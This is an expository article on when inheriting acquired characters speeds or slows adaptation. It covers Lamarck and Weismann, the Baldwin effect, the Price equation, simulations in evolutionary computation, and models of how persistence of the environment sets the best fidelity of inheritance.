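# When inheriting acquired characters speeds adaptation and when it hinders it

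## What is compared when Lamarckian and Darwinian inheritance are compared

Lamarckian inheritance is the transmission to offspring of changes that a parent underwent during its life. Under Darwinian inheritance, those changes are not passed on, and offspring start from what the parent itself inherited, plus random variation. Theorists have compared the two in mathematical models and computer simulations to find out when each would let a population adapt faster or outlast a rival. Their results disagree partly because the studies assume different environments, and partly because they compare different pairs of inheritance schemes and use different measures of success.

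When someone with soft palms takes up digging, the skin thickens into calluses. The thickened skin is an *acquired character*, a change that arises during an individual's life through learning, use, exposure or injury. The digger's *genotype* is what they inherited, including the capacity to form calluses. Their palms, shaped by both inheritance and digging, are part of their *phenotype*, the individual's observable traits. The digger's children will have soft palms, because nothing carries the state of the skin into the eggs or sperm. A *germline barrier* is any arrangement that keeps lifetime changes out of what passes to offspring, named after the line of cells that gives rise to eggs and sperm. Turney's *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* lists calluses and suntans as cases of phenotypic plasticity, an organism's ability to adapt to its environment, and calls learning its most obvious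 form.

Biologists usually identify the genotype with DNA, but a general theory needs a broader definition. Rivoire and Leibler (2013), in *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution*, define the genotype as whatever passes between generations and the phenotype as whatever determines survival and reproduction, regardless of what either is made of. A chemical mark on DNA that a parent acquires and passes on therefore counts as genotype from then on. A narrower definition can rule out the inheritance of acquired characters before any evidence is considered. Lamm and Jablonka recount in *Lamarck's Two Legacies* that in 1911 the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen defined heredity as the presence of identical genes in ancestors and descendants. By that definition, a skill passed from parent to child is not heredity, however reliably it is passed on.

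### What Lamarck proposed and what Weismann denied

In *Zoological Philosophy* (1809), the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck stated two laws. The first is that frequent use strengthens and enlarges an organ, while constant disuse weakens it until it disappears. The second is that reproduction passes these gains and losses to the next generation, provided that both sexes, or at least the parents, have undergone them. He gave the example of a bird that, after five or six years in a cage, flies worse than its wild relatives, although its parts have kept their shape. He had no doubt that the shape would also change after many generations in captivity.

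The idea behind the second law predates Lamarck. Most biologists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, including Charles Darwin, took the inheritance of acquired characters for granted. According to Lamm and Jablonka, Lamarck's new claim was that such inheritance could produce new species as well as change within a species.

August Weismann, a German biologist, broke with this consensus in the 1880s. He held that heredity is carried by a special substance in the germ cells, the germ-plasm, and that the body's other cells cannot contribute to it. He denied less than is often assumed. According to Zou's *The Germ-Plasm*, an encyclopedia article on Weismann's book of that name, he accepted that the environment could alter the germ-plasm directly, as temperature does in butterflies. He ruled out only a route from a changed part of the body to the germ cells, and he thought the facts could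 be explained without one. He argued that cave animals lose their eyes because selection in the dark no longer weeds out individuals with poor sight, not because their ancestors stopped using their eyes.

Researchers still dispute how often acquired characters pass to offspring. Lamm and Jablonka collect cases in favour of such inheritance. In migratory locusts, for instance, the effects of crowding on mothers accumulate over several generations before the migratory form fully appears. In *From Environmental Epigenetics to the Inheritance of Acquired Traits*, Mandrioli (2023) reviews work on epigenetic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. Mandrioli finds that few of the well-established effects lasting several generations are adaptive, meaning that they prepare descendants for altered conditions. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a parent's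 state may have a real effect on its descendants without benefiting them.

A theorist can leave the dispute open and ask whether, if lifetime changes could pass to offspring, lineages that passed them on would beat lineages that did not. Rivoire and Leibler ask whether natural selection could have produced a ban on flow from phenotype to genotype, whether or not that ban holds universally. If transmission would help under nearly all conditions, its rarity must come from some physical obstacle. If it would often do harm, selection may have built the barrier or kept it in place. For some environments, a separation like Weismann's is the best arrangement.

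How often Lamarckian inheritance occurs in nature hardly matters in technology, since engineers can choose whether to use it. *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (Thomsen and Rasmussen, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car. A mechanic can only replace a worn part with a new copy of the original design, but programmers can revise the software at any time and build on the revised version.

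In all this work, "Lamarckian" means only that changes acquired during life are passed to offspring. Lamarck also believed that animals' needs drive them to new habits, that effort can produce new organs, and that life tends toward greater complexity, but the models leave these ideas out. Mandrioli objects to the label because people had believed in such inheritance for about two thousand years before Lamarck, and because taking one element out of his system misrepresents the system. The objection is historically fair, but the word is now the standard name for the scheme. *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?* follows the usual practice of setting aside the differences between Lamarck's views and later versions, and keeping the inheritance of acquired characters as the core. "Darwinian" is just as loose, since Darwin thought the effects of use and disuse were heritable.

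### The three schemes

Most comparisons draw on three schemes: no learning, learning without transmission, and learning with transmission. Thomsen and Rasmussen simulate all three with simple agents, each described by a string of bits. Another string represents the environment, and an agent is fitter the better its own string matches it. An agent must also gather enough resources to replicate. Suppose, for example, that the environment's string is 1111 and a parent inherits 0110. A parent able to learn corrects its first bit before it reproduces. Random mutation aside, the offspring start with 1110 if learning is transmitted and with 0110 under the other two schemes.

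| Scheme | Parent inherits | Parent when it reproduces | Offspring start from |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0110 | 0110 | 0110 |
| Learning without transmission | 0110 | 1110 | 0110 |
| Learning with transmission | 0110 | 1110 | 1110 |

A parent that learns is equally fit whether or not it transmits what it learned. Transmission helps or harms only its descendants, so a comparison has to follow a population over several generations.

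Transmission can also be partial. Let *g* be the value of a trait that a parent inherited, *p* its value when the parent reproduces, and *τ* the transmission rate of acquired change, from 0 to 1. The offspring then start from

*g* + *τ*(*p* − *g*) + a random deviation.

If the skin on a digger's palms starts 1 millimetre thick and thickens to 3, and the random deviation is zero, the digger's children start at 1 millimetre when *τ* is 0, at 2 when *τ* is one half, and at 3 when *τ* is 1. The Darwinian case is *τ* = 0, which covers both populations that never learn and populations that learn but pass on none of what they learned.

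The literature uses "Darwinian" both for agents that do not learn and for agents that learn but do not pass on what they learned. In Thomsen and Rasmussen's simulation, the Darwinian agents do not learn, and the agents that learn without transmitting are called "Baldwinian". *Lamarck's Revenge* (2023), a study of simulated evolution in robots, uses "Darwinian" for a system in which robots learn but their offspring inherit none of it. If learners that transmit beat agents that never learn, the gain may come from the learning alone. Isolating the effect of inheritance requires comparing learning with transmission against learning without it, with everything else fixed. *Lamarck's Revenge* makes this comparison. Both of its systems have bodies, controllers and learning, with the same parameters, and only the inheritance of learned traits differs. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) compares three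 packages of update rule and inheritance rule in neural networks that compete in a simulated space, and states that these are particular implementations, not pure methods. Crediting a win there to inheritance would take further experiments that remove one component at a time.

Learning also has drawbacks, and models differ in how they account for them. Turney's list includes the energy or computing time learning takes, a vulnerable period before the individual has mastered the behaviour, and unreliability, since the right experience may never come along. A simulation that leaves out these drawbacks will overstate how well both schemes that use learning perform. Thomsen and Rasmussen therefore vary the penalty for learning and, separately, the penalty each type of agent incurs when it replicates.

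Learning with transmission also needs a way to write the acquired state back into the form that passes to offspring. With bit strings this is trivial, because the altered string can be copied directly. Turney argues that for realistic problems it will usually be intractable. In one of his own systems, the genotype was a string of bits that set the bias of a learning program, and the phenotype was the decision tree that the program built from data. Producing a tree from the bits and data was easy, but nobody knew an algorithm for getting from a tree back to the bits. This obstacle disappears when the thing that learns is also the thing that gets copied, as with a computer file.

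### The Baldwin effect

Learning can shape what later generations inherit even when parents pass on nothing they learned. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896), and Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Henry Fairfield Osborn reached the idea independently in the same year. An individual whose inherited behaviour is nearly right can learn the rest and survive, so selection begins to favour partly correct behaviour that would be useless without learning. Because learning takes time and energy, individuals that need less of it do better still, and over many generations an inborn behaviour may replace the learned one. Similarly, people who thrive because they callus easily might eventually have descendants born with thick palms.

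Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, built the first computational model of the first half. *How to Shift Bias* gives its numbers. Each of 1,000 individuals has 20 genes that set 20 switches, and each gene is 0, 1 or "?". The only good setting has all 20 switches at 1. An individual born with it has a fitness of 20, and one that never reaches it has a fitness of 1. There are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible settings, and without learning all the wrong ones are equally fit, so selection can't favor those closer to the good one. A "?" leaves its switch to be set by trial and error during life. An individual with fifteen 1s and five question marks has only 32 settings to try, so it is likely to find the good one, and with fewer question marks it would find it sooner. Learning thus turns a lone spike in fitness into a hill that selection can climb. After 50 generations the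 average fitness was about 11.6, compared with an expected value of about 1 without learning.

Hinton and Nowlan showed that learning can guide evolution, but their demonstration is weaker than it first appeared because it does not show that learning is necessary. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) shows that a large asexual population easily finds the good setting without learning, and that a sexual one may do so too, depending on its size relative to the number of settings. This is plausible because a thousand individuals over 50 generations make 50,000 tries, under 5 percent of the possible settings, whereas a random population of a few million would probably contain the good setting at the outset.

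The Baldwin effect has a purely Darwinian mechanism, although it looks Lamarckian because learned behaviour becomes inborn. In Turney's example, an animal stretches its neck to reach high leaves. On Lamarck's account, its young are born with slightly longer necks. On Baldwin's account, they inherit only the ability to stretch, which keeps the lineage alive until random variation produces longer necks for selection to favour. If every animal left the same number of young, there would be no selection, and necks would keep lengthening under Lamarckian inheritance but not under the Baldwin effect.

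### Three measures of success

The simplest measure is speed, meaning how many generations a population needs to get close to the best available trait. Thomsen and Rasmussen use it when they call a strategy superior if it "most quickly develops high fitness". Speed is a natural measure when the best trait stays the same, but it leaves out the fitness a population loses while approaching that trait and after reaching it.

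Mean fitness over a period includes those losses, so it can rank the slower population higher if the period is long enough. Suppose the highest possible fitness is 1. One population finds the best trait within 5 generations, averaging 0.4 on the way, but then stays at 0.8 because learning continues to reduce its members' fitness. Another takes 20 generations, averaging 0.5, and then stays at 1. The faster population has the higher mean fitness over the first 20 generations, 0.70 to 0.50, but the lower mean over 100 generations, 0.78 to 0.90.

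The long-run growth rate settles which of two competing populations wins in the end. If *W*ₜ is the factor by which a population grows in generation *t*, its size after *T* generations is its starting size multiplied by *W*₁ × *W*₂ × … × *W*ₜ₌ᴛ. Growth multiplies, so an ordinary average of the factors misleads. A population that doubles and then falls to a quarter has shrunk by half, since 2 × ¼ = ½, although its average growth factor is (2 + 0.25)/2 = 1.125, which looks like growth of 12.5 percent a generation. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition and give the right answer. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693 and that of ¼ is −1.386; their average is −0.347, a decline equivalent to losing about 29 percent in every generation. The long-run growth rate, written Λ, is this average taken over a very long time:

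Λ = (ln *W*₁ + ln *W*₂ + … + ln *W*ₜ₌ᴛ) / *T*, as *T* grows without limit.

Rivoire and Leibler use Λ to compare schemes of inheritance because it determines which of two populations prevails in the same fluctuating environment. If both populations are growing, the share of the one with the lower Λ falls to zero with probability 1. If total numbers are capped, that population almost surely dies out. The theorem assumes large populations and an environment whose statistics stabilize over time.

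The choice between comparing average growth and comparing Λ matters most when inherited learning works well in most generations and very badly in a few. Suppose that passing on learned traits lets a population multiply by 1.5 in nine generations out of ten, but in the tenth, conditions change and the inherited habits suit them so poorly that the population falls to a hundredth of its size. A second population passes on no learned traits and multiplies by 1.1 every generation. The first population adapts faster and has the higher average growth factor, 1.35 against 1.1. After nine generations it has grown 38-fold and the second has grown 2.4-fold. After the tenth, the first is at 38 percent of its original size and the second is at 2.6 times its original size.

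## Why passing on learned traits speeds adaptation to constant conditions

Constant conditions are the simplest case for inherited learning. *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2026) compares inheritance schemes for robots in four settings, one of which is a fixed rugged terrain. A robot on this terrain faces the same task as its parents, so whatever they learned about moving still applies. How much this speeds adaptation depends on how inherited learning combines with natural selection. In 1970 the American population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates their contributions.

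### The Price equation

For each parent, let *g* be the trait value it inherited, *w* the number of its offspring, and Δ*g* the difference between the average value its offspring inherit and its own *g*. A bar over a letter means the average over all parents, and so does E. The change in the population's average inherited value over one generation is

Δ*ḡ* = Cov(*w*, *g*)/*w̄* + E(*w* Δ*g*)/*w̄*.

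The covariance, Cov(*w*, *g*), equals E(*wg*) − *w̄ḡ*. It is positive when parents with high values of *g* tend to leave more offspring. Dividing it by *w̄* gives the selection term. The rest of the change in *ḡ* is the transmission term, which is the average change in *g* from parent to offspring, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

Suppose one parent inherited a trait value of 2 and has one offspring, while another inherited 4 and has three. The parents' average inherited value is 3. If the offspring inherit exactly what their parents inherited, their average is (2 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3.5, so selection has contributed 0.5. If both parents also raise their trait by 1 through learning and pass on half of the gain, every offspring starts 0.5 higher and the average reaches 4. The Price equation generalizes this calculation to any population, but it yields predictions only when combined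 with assumptions about selection and learning.

Under the inheritance rule introduced earlier, offspring start from *g* + *τ*(*p* − *g*) plus a random deviation, where *p* is the parent's trait when it reproduces and *τ* is the transmission rate of acquired change. In a large population the random deviations cancel out on average, which leaves a transmission term of

*τ* E[*w*(*p* − *g*)]/*w̄*.

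With Darwinian inheritance, *τ* is 0, so the term is zero. Mutation still supplies variation for selection, but in no preferred direction. With Lamarckian inheritance, the term has the same direction as learning. It has an effect even when all parents inherited the same value and selection therefore has no variation to act on.

### How fast the gap closes

Suppose the best trait value is 10 units above the inherited average. During life, learning raises every individual's trait value by 20 percent of the average gap, or 2 units, so adults are 8 units short on average. Selection then raises the inherited average by 5 percent of the remaining gap, or 0.4 units. The next generation starts 10 − 0.4 − 2 = 7.6 units short if parents transmit everything they learned, and 9.6 units short if they transmit nothing. In a population that cannot learn, selection acts on the whole gap and raises the average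 by 0.5 units, leaving a gap of 9.5. Each step is a fixed proportion of the gap, so in each case the gap shrinks by the same percentage every generation.

| Scheme | Shift from selection | Shift from transmission | Gap multiplied each generation by | Generations to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 | 13.5 |
| Learning, no transmission | 0.4 | 0 | 0.96 | 17 |
| Learning, half transmission | 0.4 | 1 | 0.86 | 4.6 |
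| Learning, full transmission | 0.4 | 2 | 0.76 | 2.5 |

Most of the speed comes from transmission, because learning closes more of the gap in a lifetime than selection does in a generation. If learning closes a share *l* of the original gap, and selection closes a share *s* of what is left, the gap is multiplied each generation by 1 − *s*(1 − *l*) − *τl*. Learners therefore evolve faster than non-learners whenever *τ* exceeds *s*, however much they learn. In this example *s* is 5 percent, so a little transmission is enough.

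Learning without transmission gives the slowest evolution of the four, but adults who learn perform better at first than adults who can't, because they begin 8 units from the best value instead of 10. On these figures they stay closer for 21 generations, until the non-learners overtake them by evolving faster.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, find a similar contrast in a model of population growth. One of two actions succeeds in each generation, and a lineage grows fastest when its members choose each action as often as it succeeds. The probability that a given action succeeds is fixed except for one permanent change. When that change happens, part of the population already has the new best behaviour, and the rest has the old one. Under selection alone, the growth lost to poor behaviour eventually shrinks at a rate of 2Δ, where Δ is the growth advantage of the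 well-adapted lineage. If the poorly adapted members learn, and pass on enough to close a share *λ* of the gap between their behaviour and the new best in each generation, the loss shrinks at a rate of −2 ln(1 − *λ*).

If the probability moves from 0.5 to 0.7, for instance, Δ is about 0.082. Selection alone gives a rate of 0.16, and inherited learning with *λ* = 0.2 gives 0.45. Selection also takes time to make the well-adapted lineage common. When that lineage is very rare, each further tenfold reduction in its starting share adds about 28 generations to the expected time, and if no individual starts with the right behaviour, the population never adapts by selection alone. Inherited learning avoids this delay, but it must be strong enough. With *λ* = 0.05 its long-run rate is only 0.10, lower than that of selection alone, because learning gradually reduces the growth advantage that would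 have let the better lineage take over. Lo and Zhao's model favours learners by leaving out mutation, which could introduce the missing behaviour, and by assuming that learning always moves toward the optimum.

### When untransmitted learning slows evolution

Selection depends on differences in fitness, and learning can shrink them. Suppose two individuals have inherited traits 11 and 9 units from the optimum, and fitness follows a bell curve, e^(−*d*²/200), where *d* is the distance from the optimum. Without learning, the nearer one leaves 22 percent more offspring. If both learn 2 units, the distances fall to 9 and 7, and the nearer one leaves only 17 percent more, because learning raises the fitness of the farther one more. If each instead closed a fifth of its own gap, the advantage would fall to 14 percent. In a 1997 simulation study, Mayley called this the hiding effect, because learning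 hides genetic differences from selection.

Paenke (2008), in *Dynamics of Evolution and Learning*, derived a general test for when this happens. The *gain function* is the fitness that an inherited value yields with learning, divided by the fitness it yields without learning:

*G*(*g*) = fitness with learning / fitness without learning.

Learning speeds evolution if *G* rises toward the fitter inherited values, slows it if *G* falls, and makes no difference if *G* is flat. In the bell-curve example, *G* is 1.22 for the individual 11 units away and 1.17 for the one 9 units away, so learning slows evolution. The proof for two individuals is that learning increases the fitter one's share of the offspring exactly when it increases the ratio of its fitness to the other's, which happens exactly when *G* is larger for the fitter one. Paenke extends the result to any number of individuals by induction,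 assuming that offspring numbers are proportional to fitness, that mutation has no bias, and that *G* does not switch between rising and falling within the population's range.

When learning moves everyone by the same amount, its effect on evolution depends on the curvature of the logarithm of fitness. Learning slows evolution if each further step toward the optimum multiplies fitness by a smaller factor than the last, as on a bell curve, and speeds it if the factor grows with each step. In Paenke's simulations of populations of 10,000, learning sped evolution when fitness was e^(4*x*²), which rises ever more steeply, and slowed it when fitness was the square root of *x*, which rises less and less steeply.

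Selection depends only on the ratios between fitnesses, so adding the same amount to everyone's fitness slows evolution. For example, if fitnesses of 1 and 2 become 2 and 3, the fitter individual's advantage drops from 100 to 50 percent. Subtracting the same amount from everyone's fitness speeds evolution, so learning can make selection more effective if it lowers everyone's fitness equally.

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, individuals that start nearer the right switch setting gain more from learning, so *G* rises toward it and learning speeds evolution. Hinton and Nowlan argued that in such a search each learning trial can be almost as useful to evolution as producing and testing a new organism, and takes much less time.

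Learning that offspring do not inherit has both sped and slowed evolution in living animals. Paenke describes a 2004 laboratory experiment by Mery and Kawecki in which learning sped the evolution of an inborn food preference in fruit flies in one set-up and slowed it in another. Paenke also reviews a computer study of recurrent neural networks by Ku and colleagues (1999), in which learning slowed evolution when offspring did not inherit the results and sped it when they did. The rates in the worked example follow the same order.

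### Ackley and Littman's experiment

David Ackley and Michael Littman made an early experimental case for passing on learned traits in *A Case for Lamarckian Evolution* (1994). Their task was max-cut, which means dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. According to Tzadik's *Review of "A Case for Lamarkian Evolution"*, a student's summary for a university seminar, they chose networks made of dense clusters with few links between them. Such networks have an enormous number of local optima, which are divisions that no small change improves even though better ones exist.

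Each individual was a string of bits, one per point, and each bit assigned its point to one of two groups. During life an individual improved its string by hill-climbing, a series of small changes that each raise the score. Individuals that were still improving got more steps. The population of about a million lived on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, with 64 individuals in each. Individuals mated only within their cell, and in each generation one individual per cell moved to a nearby cell. The grid slowed the spread of the first good solution, and better solutions often arose at the borders between areas that had settled on different ones.

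Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* describes two runs in which every individual carried an inherited string and a working copy that changed during its life. In the Lamarckian run, parents bred from the changed copy, and in the Darwinian run they bred from the string they had inherited. Individuals in both runs could improve during life, so the comparison isolates the effect of inheritance. On a network of 320 points, the Lamarckian population found the perfect solution after about 18,000 generations. The Darwinian population had not found it after 20,000, and was improving so slowly that it seemed unlikely to find it even in ten times as many. On a network of 768 points, the experiment failed to converge.

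Estimates of the advantage differ. Kelly writes that the Lamarckian solutions were almost twice as good, whereas Tzadik reads a difference of about 1.5 percent from the published graph and doubts that it justifies the trouble. Both figures are hard to interpret because the graph's scale is unexplained. The time to a perfect solution is better evidence, but it comes from only one size of network. The task also avoids the problem of writing learned traits back into genes, since parents could pass on the improved string directly.

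In comparisons covered by Paenke's review, inherited learning also did better than untransmitted learning on fixed tasks involving Boolean neural networks and a routing problem. Prellberg and Kramer (2018), in *Lamarckian Evolution of Convolutional Neural Networks*, evolved the structure of image classifiers and let each new network inherit its parent's weights, the adjustable numbers set during training. On two standard image collections, this improved data efficiency by 75 percent over baselines without weight inheritance.

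### Learning from ancestors

Hill-climbing requires an individual to test changes during its life. Nakashima and Kobayashi (2021) showed in *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* that a lineage can find the right direction from a record of what its ancestors were like, which is much less information.

In their model, each individual inherits a strategy, the set of probabilities with which it develops into one of several types. Their later review, *Population dynamics models for various forms of adaptation* (2023), gives bacteria as an example. Genetically identical cells may become normal cells, which multiply quickly, or persisters, which multiply slowly but can survive antibiotics. The environment's state varies at random from generation to generation, but the odds of each state never change, so one strategy remains the best.

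Nakashima and Kobayashi call their rule *ancestral learning*. A lineage keeps one strategy for a set number of generations. Each living descendant then works out how often its ancestors had each type during that period, and updates its strategy:

new strategy = (1 − *α*) × old strategy + *α* × ancestral frequencies,

where *α* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Nobody has to sense the environment or communicate with anyone else. The rule works because of survivorship bias: types that left many offspring are overrepresented among the ancestors of those now alive. Suppose type A leaves four offspring and type B leaves one, and the strategy produces each half of the time. Then 80 percent of the offspring have an A parent, since 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. With *α* = 1 and a long enough record, the next strategy produces A 80 percent of the time, the one after that 94 percent, and the one after that 98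 percent.

The fitness gradient is the direction in which a small change of strategy raises the long-run growth rate fastest. Nakashima and Kobayashi proved that it points from the current strategy toward the type frequencies expected among survivors' ancestors, which here means from (0.5, 0.5) toward (0.8, 0.2). A lineage's own record is an unbiased estimate of those frequencies, so each update moves the strategy up the gradient on average. The growth rate has only one peak in this model, and sufficiently small updates lead to it. In the Price equation, ancestral learning supplies a transmission term that points toward higher fitness, even though no individual knows where the optimum is.

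They also worked out how much each update gains, by extending a theorem of the British geneticist Ronald Fisher. If the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself, the selection term becomes Cov(*w*, *w*)/*w̄*, which is the variance of *w* divided by its mean. Fisher's theorem, in its simplest form, is that selection raises mean fitness by this amount in each generation, so a more varied population evolves faster. In the extended theorem, the variety that counts is among the types a single strategy produces. For a constant environment, a long record and *α* = 1, one update raises the growth rate by

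ln[1 + Var(*w*)/*w̄*²].

With types A and B, successive updates raise it by 0.31, 0.12 and 0.03. The gains shrink because a strategy that nearly always produces the best type provides little information about the alternatives. When the environment varies, the formula has an additional term for the benefit of spreading offspring across types that suit different states. A short record makes the estimate noisy and reduces the gain by an amount proportional to *α*² divided by the record's length, so a lineage with a short record does better if it learns slowly.

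For their main simulation, Nakashima and Kobayashi used three types and three states, which occurred with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. An individual had four offspring if its type matched the state and one if it did not. The population started from a single individual with equal probabilities for all types, could not exceed 30, and updated its strategies every generation with *α* = 0.01. Over 50 generations, growth rates rose faster under ancestral learning than under two forms of random mutation. One of these was a close control that differs from ancestral learning only when some types outbreed others. After 1,500 generations the most successful lineage had settled near (0.92, 0.04, 0.04). The exact optimum is about (0.87, 0.07, 0.07), and the difference lowers the growth rate by less than 1 percent. The simulation shows that a directed change in transmission raises growth rates faster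 than an undirected one, but it was small and did not include individuals that learn without transmitting.

### Local optima, costs and the end of the gain

Fast convergence helps only if the population converges on the right trait. Where there are several fitness peaks, inherited learning can move the whole population to the nearest one and keep it there. *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) analysed this using an artificial problem that divides a string of *n* bits into blocks of *k*. A block is solved when all its bits are 1, but in the first unsolved block, fewer 1s give a higher score. With blocks of three, 000 is a trap because 100 and 110 score lower and only 111 scores higher.

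Suppose a parent is trapped at 000 and its offspring mutates to 100. Under Lamarckian inheritance, the offspring learns its way back to 000 and passes on 000. The lineage escapes only if two bits mutate at once, giving 110, from which learning finds 111. If learned changes are not inherited, the offspring still learns its way back to 000 and earns that score, but it passes on 100, and one further mutation gives 110. Learning hides inherited differences, which slows the climb up a single peak but here preserves 100 as a useful intermediate.

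For large *n*, the expected number of rounds of mutation and selection grows as *n*ᵏ⁺¹ without learning, as *n*ᵏ with inherited learning, and as *n*² with untransmitted learning. These counts exclude the fitness evaluations made during learning. If each step of learning requires *n* evaluations, inherited learning needs on the order of *n*ᵏ⁺¹ evaluations and loses its advantage over no learning. Untransmitted learning needs on the order of *n*⁴, which is the most of the three when *k* is 2 and the fewest when *k* is 4 or more.

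Results on standard network problems were also mixed. Benito and colleagues allowed every method 40,000 evaluations, not counting learning steps. On max-cut, inherited and untransmitted learning nearly tied. On one set of large random networks, they averaged 23,862 and 23,857 links respectively, against 23,549 without learning. The large difference that Ackley and Littman found therefore does not hold for max-cut in general. When the task was to find the largest set of points with no links among them, untransmitted learning did clearly better on the same networks, averaging 42.1 points against 37.8 for inherited learning and 30.7 for no learning. Inherited learning saved computing time, because individuals that started from an improved solution needed less further improvement.

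Passing on improvements for only some individuals may limit the risk. *Empirical Investigation of the Benefits of Partial Lamarckianism* tested algorithms that did this. Neither passing on every individual's improvements nor passing on none was consistently faster across the test problems, and passing them on for 20 or 40 percent of individuals gave the best worst-case results. Benito and colleagues found no systematic advantage for partial transmission in their own tests, so the best rate probably depends on the problem.

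*Evolution, Learning, and Instinct*, an editorial on the Baldwin effect, adds occasional dangerous mistakes to the disadvantages of learning described earlier. The benefit of inheriting what parents learned can outweigh these disadvantages while offspring start far from the optimum, but it shrinks as they start closer. In the worked example, full transmission moves the inherited average by 2 units in the first generation, but by only 0.13 after ten more generations, when the average is 0.64 units from the optimum. Once offspring inherit the best trait, they have nothing left to learn or transmit, so any remaining disadvantage of being able to learn has no offsetting benefit for as long as conditions stay the same.

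## How long conditions must last for inheritance to pay

Offspring that inherit what their parents learned start badly if conditions have since changed. Whether inheriting learned traits still helps overall depends on how much a bad start harms the offspring and on environmental persistence, which is how strongly conditions in one generation predict those in the next.

### A model with two conditions

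Suppose each generation is either wet or dry, and every individual is born in a state suited to one or the other. Conditions stay the same from one generation to the next with probability *p*. A newborn whose state matches the conditions has a fitness of 1, and a mismatched newborn has a fitness of *s*, between 0 and 1. All survivors learn the right state before they reproduce, but too late to recover the fitness lost by being born mismatched.

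In one lineage, offspring copy the state their parent learned. All of them match if conditions have stayed the same, and none match if conditions have changed. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so only the changes affect the long-run growth rate, which is

Λ = (1 − *p*) ln *s*.

In a rival lineage, half of all newborns are in each state, whatever their parents learned. Half of them always match, so this lineage grows at

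Λ = ln((1 + *s*)/2).

Both rates are negative because the model leaves out how many offspring a matched individual has. Including that number would add the same amount to both rates and leave their order unchanged. Copying wins when the chance of change, 1 − *p*, is below

ln(2/(1 + *s*)) / ln(1/*s*).

| Fitness of a mismatched newborn | Copying beats an even split if the chance of change is below | Average duration of conditions at that point |
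|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 2.4 generations |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 3.9 generations |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 6.7 generations |

Conditions need not last long for inheritance to help. Even if a mismatch reduces a newborn's fitness by 99 percent, copying the parent does better than splitting offspring evenly between types once conditions last seven generations on average. Conditions must last longer when a mismatch is more harmful, because copying can lose nearly all of its potential growth in one generation, while an even split never loses more than half.

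Copying needs even less persistence to beat a fixed lineage, whose members are all born in the same state. Wet and dry generations are equally common in the long run, so the fixed lineage is mismatched half the time and grows at ½ ln *s*. Copying beats it whenever *p* is above one half, however much a mismatch reduces fitness. If *p* is below one half, conditions usually reverse, and copying does worse than staying fixed. Offspring would then do better to start in the state opposite to the one their parent learned, and the lineage would grow at *p* ln *s*.

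### How faithful the copy should be

A lineage can also copy imperfectly. Let the fidelity *f* be the share of offspring that start in the parent's learned state, while the rest start in the other one. At a fidelity of one half, the parent's state has no influence. If a mismatch is fatal, a share *f* of newborns survives when conditions stay the same and a share 1 − *f* survives when they change, so

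Λ = *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

The slope of this expression is *p*/*f* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which is zero when *f* = *p*. The best fidelity therefore equals the persistence of the environment. If conditions stay the same nine times out of ten, nine offspring in ten should start in the parent's state.

| Fidelity when *p* = 0.9 | Long-run growth rate | Offspring each survivor must have to keep numbers steady |
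|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.33 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | −0.47 | 1.6 |
| 1 | no lower limit | extinction at the first change |

At a fidelity of 0.99, the lineage loses only 1 percent of its newborns in most generations, but it loses 99 percent whenever conditions change. These occasional heavy losses outweigh the small benefit of high fidelity in each of the many other generations.

Copying can be more faithful when a mismatch does less harm. For any *s*, the best fidelity is (*p*(1 + *s*) − *s*)/(1 − *s*), or 1 if that is smaller. Perfect copying is best once the chance of change, 1 − *p*, falls to *s*/(1 + *s*). That is one generation in 3 if a mismatch halves fitness, one in 11 if it cuts fitness to a tenth, and one in 101 if it cuts fitness to a hundredth. An even split is best only when *p* is one half.

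Learning makes no difference when a mismatch is fatal, because every survivor was born in the right state. The rule *f* = *p* therefore also holds for organisms that never learn but inherit a state that occasionally switches at random.

### Switching at the pace of the environment

Lachmann and Jablonka (1996), in *The Inheritance of Phenotypes*, analysed random switching of this kind in asexual organisms. In their model, the environment alternates between two states, each lasting *n* generations. Offspring inherit their parent's phenotype, but each switches to the alternative with probability *m*, whatever the conditions. The best value of *m* is about 1/*n*.

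The result is easy to derive when a mismatch is fatal. In every *n* generations, conditions stay the same *n* − 1 times and change once, so the lineage's size is multiplied by (1 − *m*)ⁿ⁻¹*m*. This is largest when *m* = 1/*n*. Lachmann and Jablonka proved that the rule also holds approximately for milder mismatches if *n* is large. When the two conditions last for different lengths of time, the best rate of switching out of each state depends on how long the conditions that favour it last.

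The switching rate affects growth substantially. Lachmann and Jablonka give an example in which individuals matched to current conditions have a growth factor of 1.1, mismatched ones have 0.9, and conditions flip every 27 generations. A type that switches at a rate of 0.05 grows by 3 percent per generation, whereas one that switches at 0.001 shrinks by 1 percent. Over a cycle of 54 generations, the faster switcher gains roughly eightfold on the slower one. As cycles lengthen, a type with a well-tuned rate gains a larger advantage over one that never switches, because its average growth factor approaches 1.1. The type that never switches is in the right state half the time, so its average stays at √(1.1 × 0.9), or 0.995.

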